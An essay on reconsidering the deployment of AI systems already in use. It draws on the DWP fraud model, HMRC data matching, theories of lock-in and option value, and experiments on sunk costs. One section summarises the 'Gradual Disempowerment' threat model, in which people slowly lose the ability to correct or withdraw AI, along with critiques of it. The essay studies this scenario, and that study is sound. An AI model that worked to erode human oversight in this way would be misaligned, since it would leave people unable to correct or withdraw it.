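# Reopening the decision to deploy an AI system that is already in use

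## What it means to reopen a deployment decision

A deployment decision is the decision to put an AI system into use for a stated purpose, under stated conditions, on the evidence then available. Government departments, hospitals and companies make such decisions before the system has handled most of its cases. Afterwards, suppliers update their models, the population that the system scores changes, regulators write new rules, and better or cheaper tools appear. Reopening the decision means reconsidering it while the system is running, with the power to confirm, restrict, suspend, replace or end the deployment. Many organisations treat the first approval as final because they have spent the money, their staff and users have come to depend on the system, and the people who approved it are often still there to defend it.

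### One fraud model and three questions

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. In 2021–22, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which covers work by the National Audit Office (NAO), the state's spending auditor. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. The riskiest go to an employee, who approves or declines the payment.

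Someone who objects to this arrangement may mean that the department got a particular case wrong, that the model does not perform as its approvers expected, or that the department should not be using the model at all. People can easily answer one of these complaints and think they have answered another.

Appeals deal with individual cases. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's public record from December 2025, says claimants can challenge a refusal in the standard way, with "no distinct process for the model". The employee who handles the request does not see the risk score or know that the model sent the case, because the department wants to guard against bias. A successful appeal therefore corrects one payment and probably leaves little record of the model's involvement.

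DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, examines the model's performance by comparing groups of claimants on two rates: the share of a group's requests that the model flagged as high risk, and the share of those flagged requests that an employee then refused. If both rates are high for a group, the department takes this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. If the model flags a group more often but staff refuse its flagged requests no more often, there is no such evidence to justify the extra flags. The analysts found this second pattern for non-UK nationals. The results were worse for some older age groups, whose requests were flagged more often and, once flagged, refused less often. Overall, the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. However, the department counts every refusal of a flagged request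 as a correct referral, so a wrongful refusal improves the model's figures.

The department concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running, and said it would retrain it. Performance figures alone could not have settled whether the model should run at all. The department also weighed its duty to protect public money, the rule that a human makes every payment decision, and the delay to legitimate claimants, a median of one day. The only alternatives it discussed were doing nothing and demanding full evidence from every applicant. Its stated reasons include no estimate of what a simpler targeting rule would catch. The department put fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, on £0.8 billion paid out, but that is the loss with the model and the other fraud controls in place. It said the model helped to more than halve the problem, but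 did not say how much the model contributed.

Reopening a deployment decision means asking whether the system should run at all. Appeals and performance monitoring supply evidence for that question but cannot settle it. Sometimes a model should be withdrawn even though it does exactly what its approvers expected, because the law has changed, a simple rule now works as well, or the approval was a mistake from the beginning. A model that falls short of expectations may still be better than any available replacement.

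### What a review can decide

Reviewability is how far someone can in practice reopen the decision, given the records, the reviewers' authority and the available alternatives. It differs from reversibility, which is how far anyone can undo the deployment and its effects. A department might switch off a scoring model in an afternoon, but the families it wrongly refused would still have gone without the money. A system that is easy to remove may also run for years because nobody has the standing to question it.

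A review can end in several ways:

- Confirm: the operator carries on under the same terms and writes down why.
- Add conditions: the operator may continue only with, say, an extra check or closer monitoring.
- Narrow the use: the system stays, for fewer people, places or kinds of decision.
- Suspend: the operator stops relying on the system while someone investigates.
- Replace: another system or process takes over the work.
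- End: the operator stops the activity, or goes on without any such tool.
- Repair past harm: the operator finds the people whom the system harmed, reconsiders their cases and compensates them where that is due. This can accompany any of the other outcomes, including confirmation.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a limit on use may have little effect if it appears only in technical documentation; it must also appear in the screens and procedures that staff work with. The paper also distinguishes suspending a system from banning tests of it. An agency could continue evaluating a suspended system under safeguards, as long as it stopped making the disputed adverse decisions.

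On this list, DWP's July 2025 decision was a confirmation. The promised retraining was not a condition, because the department agreed to measure the disparities again afterwards but attached no consequence to the result.

A Child Benefit scheme run by the tax authority, HMRC, is an example of reopening a deployment decision to add conditions and repair harm, although the scheme used data matching and not machine learning. In August 2025, after a pilot the year before, HMRC began the first rollout, comparing Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible people, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Problems emerged in mid-October, and over the following weeks HMRC reinstated some payments automatically and let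 claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. When it relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before payments stopped. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC put the savings from the first rollout at £60 million.

### The records a reviewer needs

Most research on accountable algorithms has tried to make the models themselves easier to understand. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that this focus is too narrow. It draws on English administrative law, under which courts supervise public bodies. Judges usually ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether the decision was right. They check whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the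 whole decision to someone else. Administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and for decades courts have reviewed decisions without being able to see into officials' minds, by examining the process around them. The paper proposes reviewing automated decisions in the same way.

They divided the life of an automated process into four stages and listed the kinds of record that would let an outsider reconstruct each.

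| Stage | Steps | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The system's aim and justification; the process it replaces; board minutes; risks and mitigations; plans for reassessment; contracts and rights to audit suppliers |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from; which proxies the developers chose and why; methods they tried and discarded; test results; managers' approvals |
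| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Operating procedures and staff training; inputs and outputs; what users saw; what the human in the process did; what followed from the decision |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Why an audit took place and what it found; remedial action; what the organisation released, to whom and on what basis |

The commissioning records matter most to anyone reopening a deployment decision, because they contain the original argument for using the system. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that other accounts of machine learning as a sequence of steps tended to leave out procurement, impact assessment and what happens after deployment. They also insisted on records of what staff actually do, since daily practice drifts from the written procedure.

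The three researchers argue against relying on explanations of the model partly because faults can begin outside it. An organisation may use a sound model for a bad purpose, or build it on a poor assumption about the people it will score, and explaining the model's inner workings will reveal neither. Relying on explanations also leaves the detection of faults to the people being assessed, who seldom have much choice about whether an algorithm assesses them. Attention to the model can also produce what the researchers called unwitting opacity, in which those in charge never think to record the organisational decisions around it. In the DWP case, even a perfect explanation of why the model flagged one request would not help a reviewer judge whether the department should be scoring requests.

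Cobbe and colleagues wanted records that are relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Recording everything is a poor remedy because too many logs can overwhelm reviewers, and a full archive of decisions about vulnerable people is itself a privacy risk.

Their framework makes review possible but gives nobody the power to stop a system, and they conceded that even useful transparency "will only go so far" without mechanisms of accountability and control. The framework is also limited because it draws on judicial review, which mostly leaves the merits of a decision to the public body that made it. Whether a system should still be running is largely a question of merits. Good records let a reviewer see how the system came to be approved, but someone must still judge whether approving it was wise.

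### From evidence to a decision

In AI safety, "corrigibility" usually describes a machine that accepts correction. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) applies the term to institutions and defines "authoritative corrigibility" as the capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical means to carry out that response. The authority may be in management, procurement or a regulator. An advisory panel does not qualify if its findings never reach the people who control the contract or the deployment. An institution can keep the system after a review and still meet the standard if it documents its reasons and leaves the decision open to revision.

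Evidence can get lost along this route because nobody writes it down, because those who hold it cannot reach a decision-maker, or because it reaches only people with no authority to act. Tran gives the example of corporate AI-ethics staff, who may see a risk clearly but have no decision rights and suffer personally for speaking up. An official with full authority may also know the adverse evidence and choose to do nothing. The remaining safeguard is then a written reason for inaction that others can review.

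Authority alone is not enough to reopen a deployment decision. In one hypothetical hospital, an oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. Tran calls what this hospital lacks "retained option value", meaning the practical room to change course that remains after a commitment. In a second hypothetical hospital, moving to another system would be technically straightforward, but no responsible body is required to consider a challenge to the current one.

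This is one author's proposal, based on a review of 72 references, and nobody has yet tested the mechanism. Tran compared the United States, China and France and found many documents about resources and formal mandates, but few that followed a single challenge through to an implemented correction. Tran also cautions against reading too much into cancellations, since an agency may drop a system because of a budget cut without learning whether it worked.

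### Four conditions

These works suggest that a deployment decision stays open only if there is a record of why someone approved the system, a trigger that obliges someone to look again, a reviewer with authority, and a workable alternative. Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a good review, since an official can know the evidence and still decline to act.

Without a record of why a system was approved, a reviewer cannot tell whether the facts have changed or the approval never had a sound basis. HMRC dropped an early check against payroll tax records between its pilot and its first rollout, and the National Audit Office reported that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the decisions taken. If an organisation does not record why it made such a change, later reviewers cannot know whether somebody considered the risk and accepted it or never noticed it, and the two failures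 need different remedies.

Secrecy can have a similar effect for anyone outside the organisation. In its public record of the advances model, DWP withheld the scale of use, the architecture and the training data. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* says the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the post-Brexit rights of European citizens in Britain, saw classified material. IMA (2026) reported that it was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but could not publish its grounds. The department has a reason for caution, since fraudsters could read a published list of risk factors too, but people who cannot see the classified material have to take the IMA's assurance on trust.

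A review trigger is an event, threshold or date that obliges someone to reopen the decision. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes machine-readable permits that an authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident. It could also do so if the supporting evidence turns out to have errors or gaps, if the system changes more than the permit allows, or if regulators change their thresholds. Legislators can disable that last trigger by grandfathering, which exempts systems already in use from a new rule. They can instead force a review with a sunset clause, which ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it.

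Without triggers for reopening the decision, adverse findings accumulate in monitoring reports and nobody has to respond. Weak triggers can be almost as bad. DWP retrains its model if performance drops significantly or an assessment finds disparities, so under those terms alone it could retrain the model every year without asking whether to keep it. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department planned a stronger check, with quarterly assessments that would each include a decision on whether to continue in live service, but the assessment it published in July 2025 covers twelve months.

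Outside pressure also played a part. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that DWP then committed to publishing its bias analysis. The correspondence has continued with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, which concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

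The Committee can embarrass a department and demand answers, but it cannot switch the model off. DWP can, but it also built the model, runs it and reports the savings. An operator may ignore an independent reviewer that has no authority, but if the operator makes the decision, it is reviewing its own work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that each institution name in advance who can suspend use and how it will reconsider past decisions. This at least prevents everyone from seeing the problem while each office thinks the decision is another's to make. Whether the named person has the legal power to act depends on the jurisdiction and the product.

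The last condition is a fallback, meaning the person, process or other system that does the work when the AI system is off. Before DWP introduced the model and its other data-driven controls, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. It paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, so a return to appointments would need many more staff, and a reviewer who found against the model would face that staffing cost immediately. The decision to stop using a model is easier early on. DWP is now testing a separate model to select existing claims for review, and its permanent secretary has said the department would consider alternatives if that model did not perform as expected, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

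Tran regards a list of other vendors, or a contractual right to terminate, as weak evidence that an alternative exists. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know how to do the work are stronger evidence. All three cost money while the system is running well. An operator that doesn't spend that money may later be locked in, meaning that leaving costs more than those in charge will pay, even if a better option exists.

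## Theories of why decisions harden, and what an open decision is worth

Whether a fallback is worth paying for depends on how fast the decision to deploy hardens and how much the operator would gain from being able to stop using the system. Scholars of technology have mostly studied how such decisions harden, while economists have tried to put a price on being able to reverse them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

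David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were well known, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

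Studying the technology for longer before using it does not easily solve this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that many effects appear only once people have built a technology into products, deployed it and scaled it up. Those steps also make it harder to change. The same can happen with a single AI deployment. Before launch, a hospital has only test results. After three years it knows how the system performs on real patients, but it may have arranged its shifts, software and training around the system.

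Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer choices that are cheap to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they remove it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain his related idea of "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out wrong. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Large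 units are often cheaper to run, so following this advice means giving up some economies of scale.

He also described what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast high demand and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecast came true. The circle hides the error because nobody finds out how people would have managed with less power.

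Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's advice requires the foresight he says people lack. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy also rejected the general advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so the number of options matters little. The desirable ones need to survive, and judging whether they will takes some ability to predict. Mistakes may also turn out to be rare or trivial, and it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible solution when a problem is urgent.

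This is a strong objection to choosing under complete ignorance, but few decisions are like that. Croy observed that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol ones. He concluded that developers should always pursue some corrigible options, but that not every technology has to be corrigible. Someone approving an AI system today can usually learn something from similar systems and find out what it would cost to keep the old process going. The resulting estimates are rough, but they are enough to compare a cheap exit with an expensive one.

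Genus and Stirling find a different gap in Collingridge's theory. He wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched, in a debate that included people decision-makers usually leave out, but he did not explain how to identify the people affected or how they would get their way against more powerful interests. His theory helps with choosing a system that can be changed later, but much less with deciding who should be able to insist on the change.

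### How sensible choices can produce lock-in

Collingridge attributed entrenchment to technologies coming to depend on one another. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a market can get stuck even if everyone in it chooses sensibly. He developed his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

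Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be one of two types. Type R starts with a preference for A, and type S starts with a preference for B. Each adopter picks whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. The payoffs depend on how many earlier adopters chose each technology, written here as nA and nB:

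| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

The numbers aR, bR, aS and bS are what each technology is worth before anyone has adopted it, so aR is greater than bR, and bS is greater than aS. The numbers r and s are how much each earlier adopter adds to that worth. If they are positive, the technology improves with use, perhaps because engineers learn from experience with it.

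The process then runs as follows:

1. At the beginning every R adopter chooses A and every S adopter chooses B. A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin.
2. If B gets far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the R adopters' preference for A, and they switch to B. This happens when B's lead is greater than (aR − bR) / r. In the same way, S adopters switch to A when A's lead is greater than (bS − aS) / s.
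3. With enough arrivals, the random movement is certain to cross one of these limits. After that both types choose the same technology, so its lead grows with every arrival and the other never recovers.

Suppose R adopters prefer A by 5 points, S adopters prefer B by 5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. A lead of three adds 6 points, so once either technology is three ahead, everyone afterwards picks it. If R adopters preferred A by 9 points, B would need a lead of five to win them over, and the probability that everyone would end up choosing A would be 5/8. An observer who knows all the payoffs can calculate those odds but can't predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive.

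The winner may also be the worse technology. In a simpler market where all adopters are alike, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 in value with each user, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and later adopters pick it too. After twenty adopters, A is worth 30 to the next one. If those twenty had all chosen B, it would be worth 68. A small subsidy for B no longer helps, because B still has no users and is worth only 8. The subsidy would have to exceed 22 to attract the next adopter, and the gap widens each time someone chooses A.

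None of this happens if a technology gets worse or more expensive as more people use it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, because engineers use up the best dam sites first. Adopters then move to whichever technology is less used, and the two share the market. They can also share it if the benefits of experience eventually level off.

Arthur assumed that adopters never reconsider their choice, cannot wait for a better version, and get nothing from later improvements. So his model explains how the alternatives available to everybody can dwindle, but it cannot predict what one organisation would do when reviewing a single AI deployment. His remarks on real cases come closer to that situation. He wrote that people most often adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, and that users and supporting equipment then adapt to it. When the conditions change, better alternatives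 cannot get started, even though the original decision may have been sound.

### Keyboards, railways and governments

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in the 1870s to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Typists stayed with it after the jamming problem had gone, even though inventors kept offering improvements, including seven patented in the United States and Britain between 1909 and 1924 and the later Dvorak layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the layout lasted because employers bought the machines that typists could use, and typists learned the layout that employers had bought.

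*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) objected that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The ergonomic studies it cites gave Dvorak an advantage of only about 2 to 6 per cent, whereas Arthur had repeated a report of 35 per cent. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) described QWERTY's inefficiency as a misconception that David's article had helped to establish. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory market and never saw participants stay with an inferior product for good. They concluded that the danger lay more in theorists' minds than in real markets.

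Arthur's mathematics still holds, because these objections concern how often the mechanism leads to a bad result, which a model cannot show. Proving that a lock-in is harmful requires showing that a better option exists and that the gain would cover the cost of switching. If a new keyboard makes typists 3 per cent faster and retraining costs more than that is worth, they are right to keep the old one. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* adds that people may stay with an old technology because none of them would gain by switching alone, even though they would all gain by switching together.

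Harmful lock-in is also hard to prove because nobody keeps developing the losing technology. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have outdone petrol cars if they had received the same development, but nobody will ever be able to make that comparison. The shortage of agreed examples could therefore mean that harmful lock-in is rare, or only that it is hard to detect. A reviewer of an AI system has the same difficulty when the only alternative is a manual process that the organisation stopped improving when it bought the system.

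Governments and wars can end a lock-in by making everyone change together. A track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains, so no company wants to change alone. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a long commercial fight over track width, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty, according to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

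Governments also find it hard to reverse decisions. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that political institutions are likely to be harder to change than markets. A firm that keeps a bad technology may lose customers to a rival. A government department usually has no rival, and no profits by which to judge its performance. It has several disputed goals, and its results are hard to trace to particular policies. Politicians may leave office before the benefits of an expensive change appear. People who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors, and those who benefit from an arrangement can use the power it gives them to protect it.

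DWP's fraud model fits part of this description, since DWP has no competitor whose results would show whether a simpler targeting rule works as well. Pierson's argument gives reasons to expect public systems to outlast their usefulness more often than private ones. It doesn't measure how often they do, and a department may keep a system for years because it works well.

### What an exit is worth

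In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on unspoiled land. If people expect to learn more about the land's value later, building now makes that knowledge useless. Ordinary calculations leave out the expected gain from keeping the choice open until more is known, which economists call quasi-option value. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will favour the irreversible choice too much.

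A simple example shows how much an open decision can be worth. An organisation is considering an AI system that will run for five years. The system has a 0.7 probability of working, in which case it yields 10 a year. Otherwise it loses 20 a year. The example ignores discounting, so a gain in year five counts as much as one in year one.

If the organisation cannot leave, a working system brings in 5 × 10 = 50 and a failing one loses 5 × 20 = 100. The expected value is:

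0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−100) = 35 − 30 = 5

Now suppose that a review after year one always detects failure, and that leaving costs 5. A working system still brings in 50. A failing one loses 20 in its only year, plus the 5 for leaving:

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−25) = 35 − 7.5 = 27.5

If the review comes after year three, and leaving by then costs 20, a failing system loses 60 over the three years plus the exit cost:

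0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−80) = 35 − 24 = 11

The early review adds 22.5 to the value of the project and the late one adds 6. Of the 16.5 difference, 12 comes from running a failing system for two more years and 4.5 from the higher exit cost. The organisation should be willing to pay up to 22.5 at the start for an early review and a cheap exit.

In this example, being able to leave is worth nothing without the review, because an organisation that had learned nothing by the end of year one would still expect to gain 1 a year on average, and so would carry on. The review is also worth nothing if the organisation cannot leave, or if leaving costs more than the losses it would avoid. After year three those losses are 40, so if leaving costs more than that, even a perfect review would not change the decision.

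Real reviews make mistakes. Let d be the share of failing systems that a review catches, and f the share of working systems that it wrongly condemns. Catching a failure after year one saves four years of losses, less the exit cost, which is 80 − 5 = 75. Ending a working system by mistake gives up four years of gains and adds the exit cost, for a loss of 45. If the organisation always acts on the review, the expected value is:

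5 + (0.3 × 75 × d) − (0.7 × 45 × f) = 5 + 22.5d − 31.5f

The same reasoning for year three gives 5 + 6d − 28f. Some results:

| Quality of the review | After year one, exit costs 5 | After year three, exit costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 27.5 | 11.0 |
| Catches 80% of failures, no false alarms | 23.0 | 9.8 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly condemns 10% of working systems | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly condemns 20% | 16.7 | 4.2 |

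The last figure in the year-three column is below 5, so an organisation with that review would do better to ignore it. False alarms matter a lot in this example because most systems work.

Collingridge's dilemma appears if the early review has less evidence. Suppose that after year one reviewers catch only half of the failures and reject a fifth of the working systems. The project is then worth about 10, slightly less than with a perfect review after year three. An organisation that holds both reviews gets about 13. A weak early review is therefore still worth having, but its decision shouldn't be final.

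The example also supports Croy's point that investing in flexibility requires some prediction. If a failing system lost only 3 a year instead of 20, a perfect review after year one would add only 2.1 to the project's value, and an expensive fallback would be a waste of money. The value of being able to stop also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. A benefits agency will undervalue it if it leaves out the hardship of people it wrongly refuses.

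### When it makes sense to stay

The more it costs to leave, the surer a reviewer needs to be that the system is failing before leaving is justified. After year one in the example, with four years still to run, staying has an expected value of 40 − 120p, where p is the probability that the system is failing. Leaving costs 5, so the organisation should leave if p is above 37.5 per cent. After year three, when leaving costs 20, p must be above about 67 per cent. If leaving were free, the threshold would be one third in both years. Two competent reviewers with the same evidence can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions if leaving costs more for one than for the other.

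Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a further argument for delay in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a study of how firms enter and leave markets. A firm that closes a loss-making plant gives up the chance to benefit if conditions improve, and it may have to pay heavily to reopen. Keeping the plant running at a loss for a while can therefore be rational. The more uncertain the future and the higher the cost of leaving or returning, the larger the loss the firm should accept.

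Suppose an AI system will lose 4 this year. At the end of the year a court will decide whether the operator may use it for a profitable new purpose. With probability 0.4 the ruling is favourable, and the system earns 10 a year for three more years. Otherwise it would lose 10 a year. Leaving costs 5, now or later. The operator has three choices:

- Leave now: −5.
- Stay for all four years whatever happens: −4 + (0.4 × 30) − (0.6 × 30) = −10.
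- Stay for one year, then leave if the ruling is unfavourable: −4 + (0.4 × 30) − (0.6 × 5) = 5.

Waiting is the best option here, although a reviewer who compared only the first two would leave at once. It is best partly because leaving is final. If the operator could switch the system off now and restart it at no cost after a favourable ruling, doing so would be worth −5 + (0.4 × 30) = 7, which is more than waiting is worth. Waiting is better only if restarting costs more than 5. If an operator can suspend and restart a system cheaply, it therefore has much less reason to run it at a loss while waiting.

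This argument is easy to abuse, because someone can always say that things may improve next year. Waiting has value only if information that could change the decision is on its way. A reviewer can fairly ask what that information is, when it will arrive, and what result would lead the operator to stop using the system. If nobody can answer, the operator has in effect decided to keep it.

These sums exclude the money already spent on the system. If building it cost 40, subtracting that from each option would give −45, −50 and −35, leaving the order unchanged. This is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover, so it gives no reason to stay. The exit cost of 5 is a switching cost, which the operator pays only by leaving, so a rational reviewer should count it. Tran points out that an organisation leaving a cloud provider, for example, may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets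 and retrain staff.

People who defend a system often confuse sunk costs with switching costs, and "we have invested too much to stop" can mean either. A licence fee for the current year is sunk once the operator has paid it. A fee for ending a contract early is a switching cost, even if the operator signed the contract years ago. If the operator could sell the hardware, the resale price is not sunk, and it counts in favour of leaving. An official who would be embarrassed by a reversal faces a real future cost, but it falls on the official, and the organisation should not count it. Psychological commitment can lead people to count sunk costs anyway, and they will then keep the system longer than Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning would justify.

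### When reliance weakens the people who could reverse it

The theories so far assume that someone will remain able to judge the system and act, even if withdrawing it becomes harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliance on capable AI could erode that ability too. The paper suggests that humanity could permanently lose its influence through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, with no machine plotting against anyone. Most accounts of catastrophic risk from AI instead describe a sudden seizure of control.

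The researchers start with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. More importantly, the researchers argue, these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on security forces whose members can refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, and voting may become a formality.

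Their closest historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxes. Governments of these states tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and is still one.

Several of their mechanisms affect whether anyone can reopen a decision. Firms and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, even before it can do the work, which would leave fewer people able to run a fallback. Officials may find AI-run processes too complex to review without more AI. A firm that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. In the terms of the worked example, using the system raises the cost of leaving and lowers the chance that a review will catch a failure.

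Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society would rescue another. If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their gains on shaping regulation and public opinion. The researchers think intervention is still possible and propose measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people forgo by keeping a limit, the more incentive they have to get around it.

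Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this account includes almost nothing that would slow disempowerment, since feedback always makes matters worse and people mostly look on. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did when they struck in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also doubits that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.

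It is fair to criticise the disempowerment argument for covering resistance only briefly, but Kulveit and colleagues do suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it became effective, and that competition would penalise countries that held back. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which is much the same process Pierson described. Conflict over AI could therefore reopen some decisions and make others harder to change.

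The argument also assumes that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. If AI takes over only some tasks and institutions still need people for the rest, much of the pressure would disappear. The claim about a whole civilisation also does not follow from what happens in one organisation. A hospital that has lost its skilled staff can hire from other hospitals, unless they have all made the same choice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they list how much influence people can lose before they can no longer recover it as an open research question.

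## Experiments on people who must reconsider their own decisions

An organisation that keeps the skills and authority to withdraw an AI system may still leave the decision to the people who approved it. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1970s and call the problem escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. People may do this to justify their original choice, or because stopping would seem to waste the money already spent. Handing the review to a colleague could help with self-justification, but it would do much less about the reluctance to waste money, because the colleague would also know how much had been spent.

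### Having made the choice

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students act out an investment decision. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would get research money, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to allocate more money. Students whose own choice had failed put more into that division than students whose own choice had succeeded put into theirs.

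Later attempts to repeat this result have mostly been disappointing. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation, as participants invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment*, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, had already found that responsibility contributes to escalation but that people also escalate without it.

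Staw's design also makes it hard to tell self-justification from an honest difference of opinion, even with a larger sample. The students who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, while the others inherited a stranger's choice. After one bad result, the choosers might still have had more faith in their division for the same reasons they picked it. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling participants to imagine they made a particular decision, but then participants are only imagining that they are responsible.

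### Having spent the money

Past spending made a much larger difference in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine being the president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10 per cent of the funds. Another group got the same news about the rival, but their company had not started such a plane, and they had to decide whether to spend its last $1 million of research money on one. Two more groups judged the same situations as outsiders, with the company described as a firm called Acme.

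The table shows how many would have spent the money:

| Participant's position | Project nearly finished | Project not started |
|---|---|---|
| President of the company | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Outside judge | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

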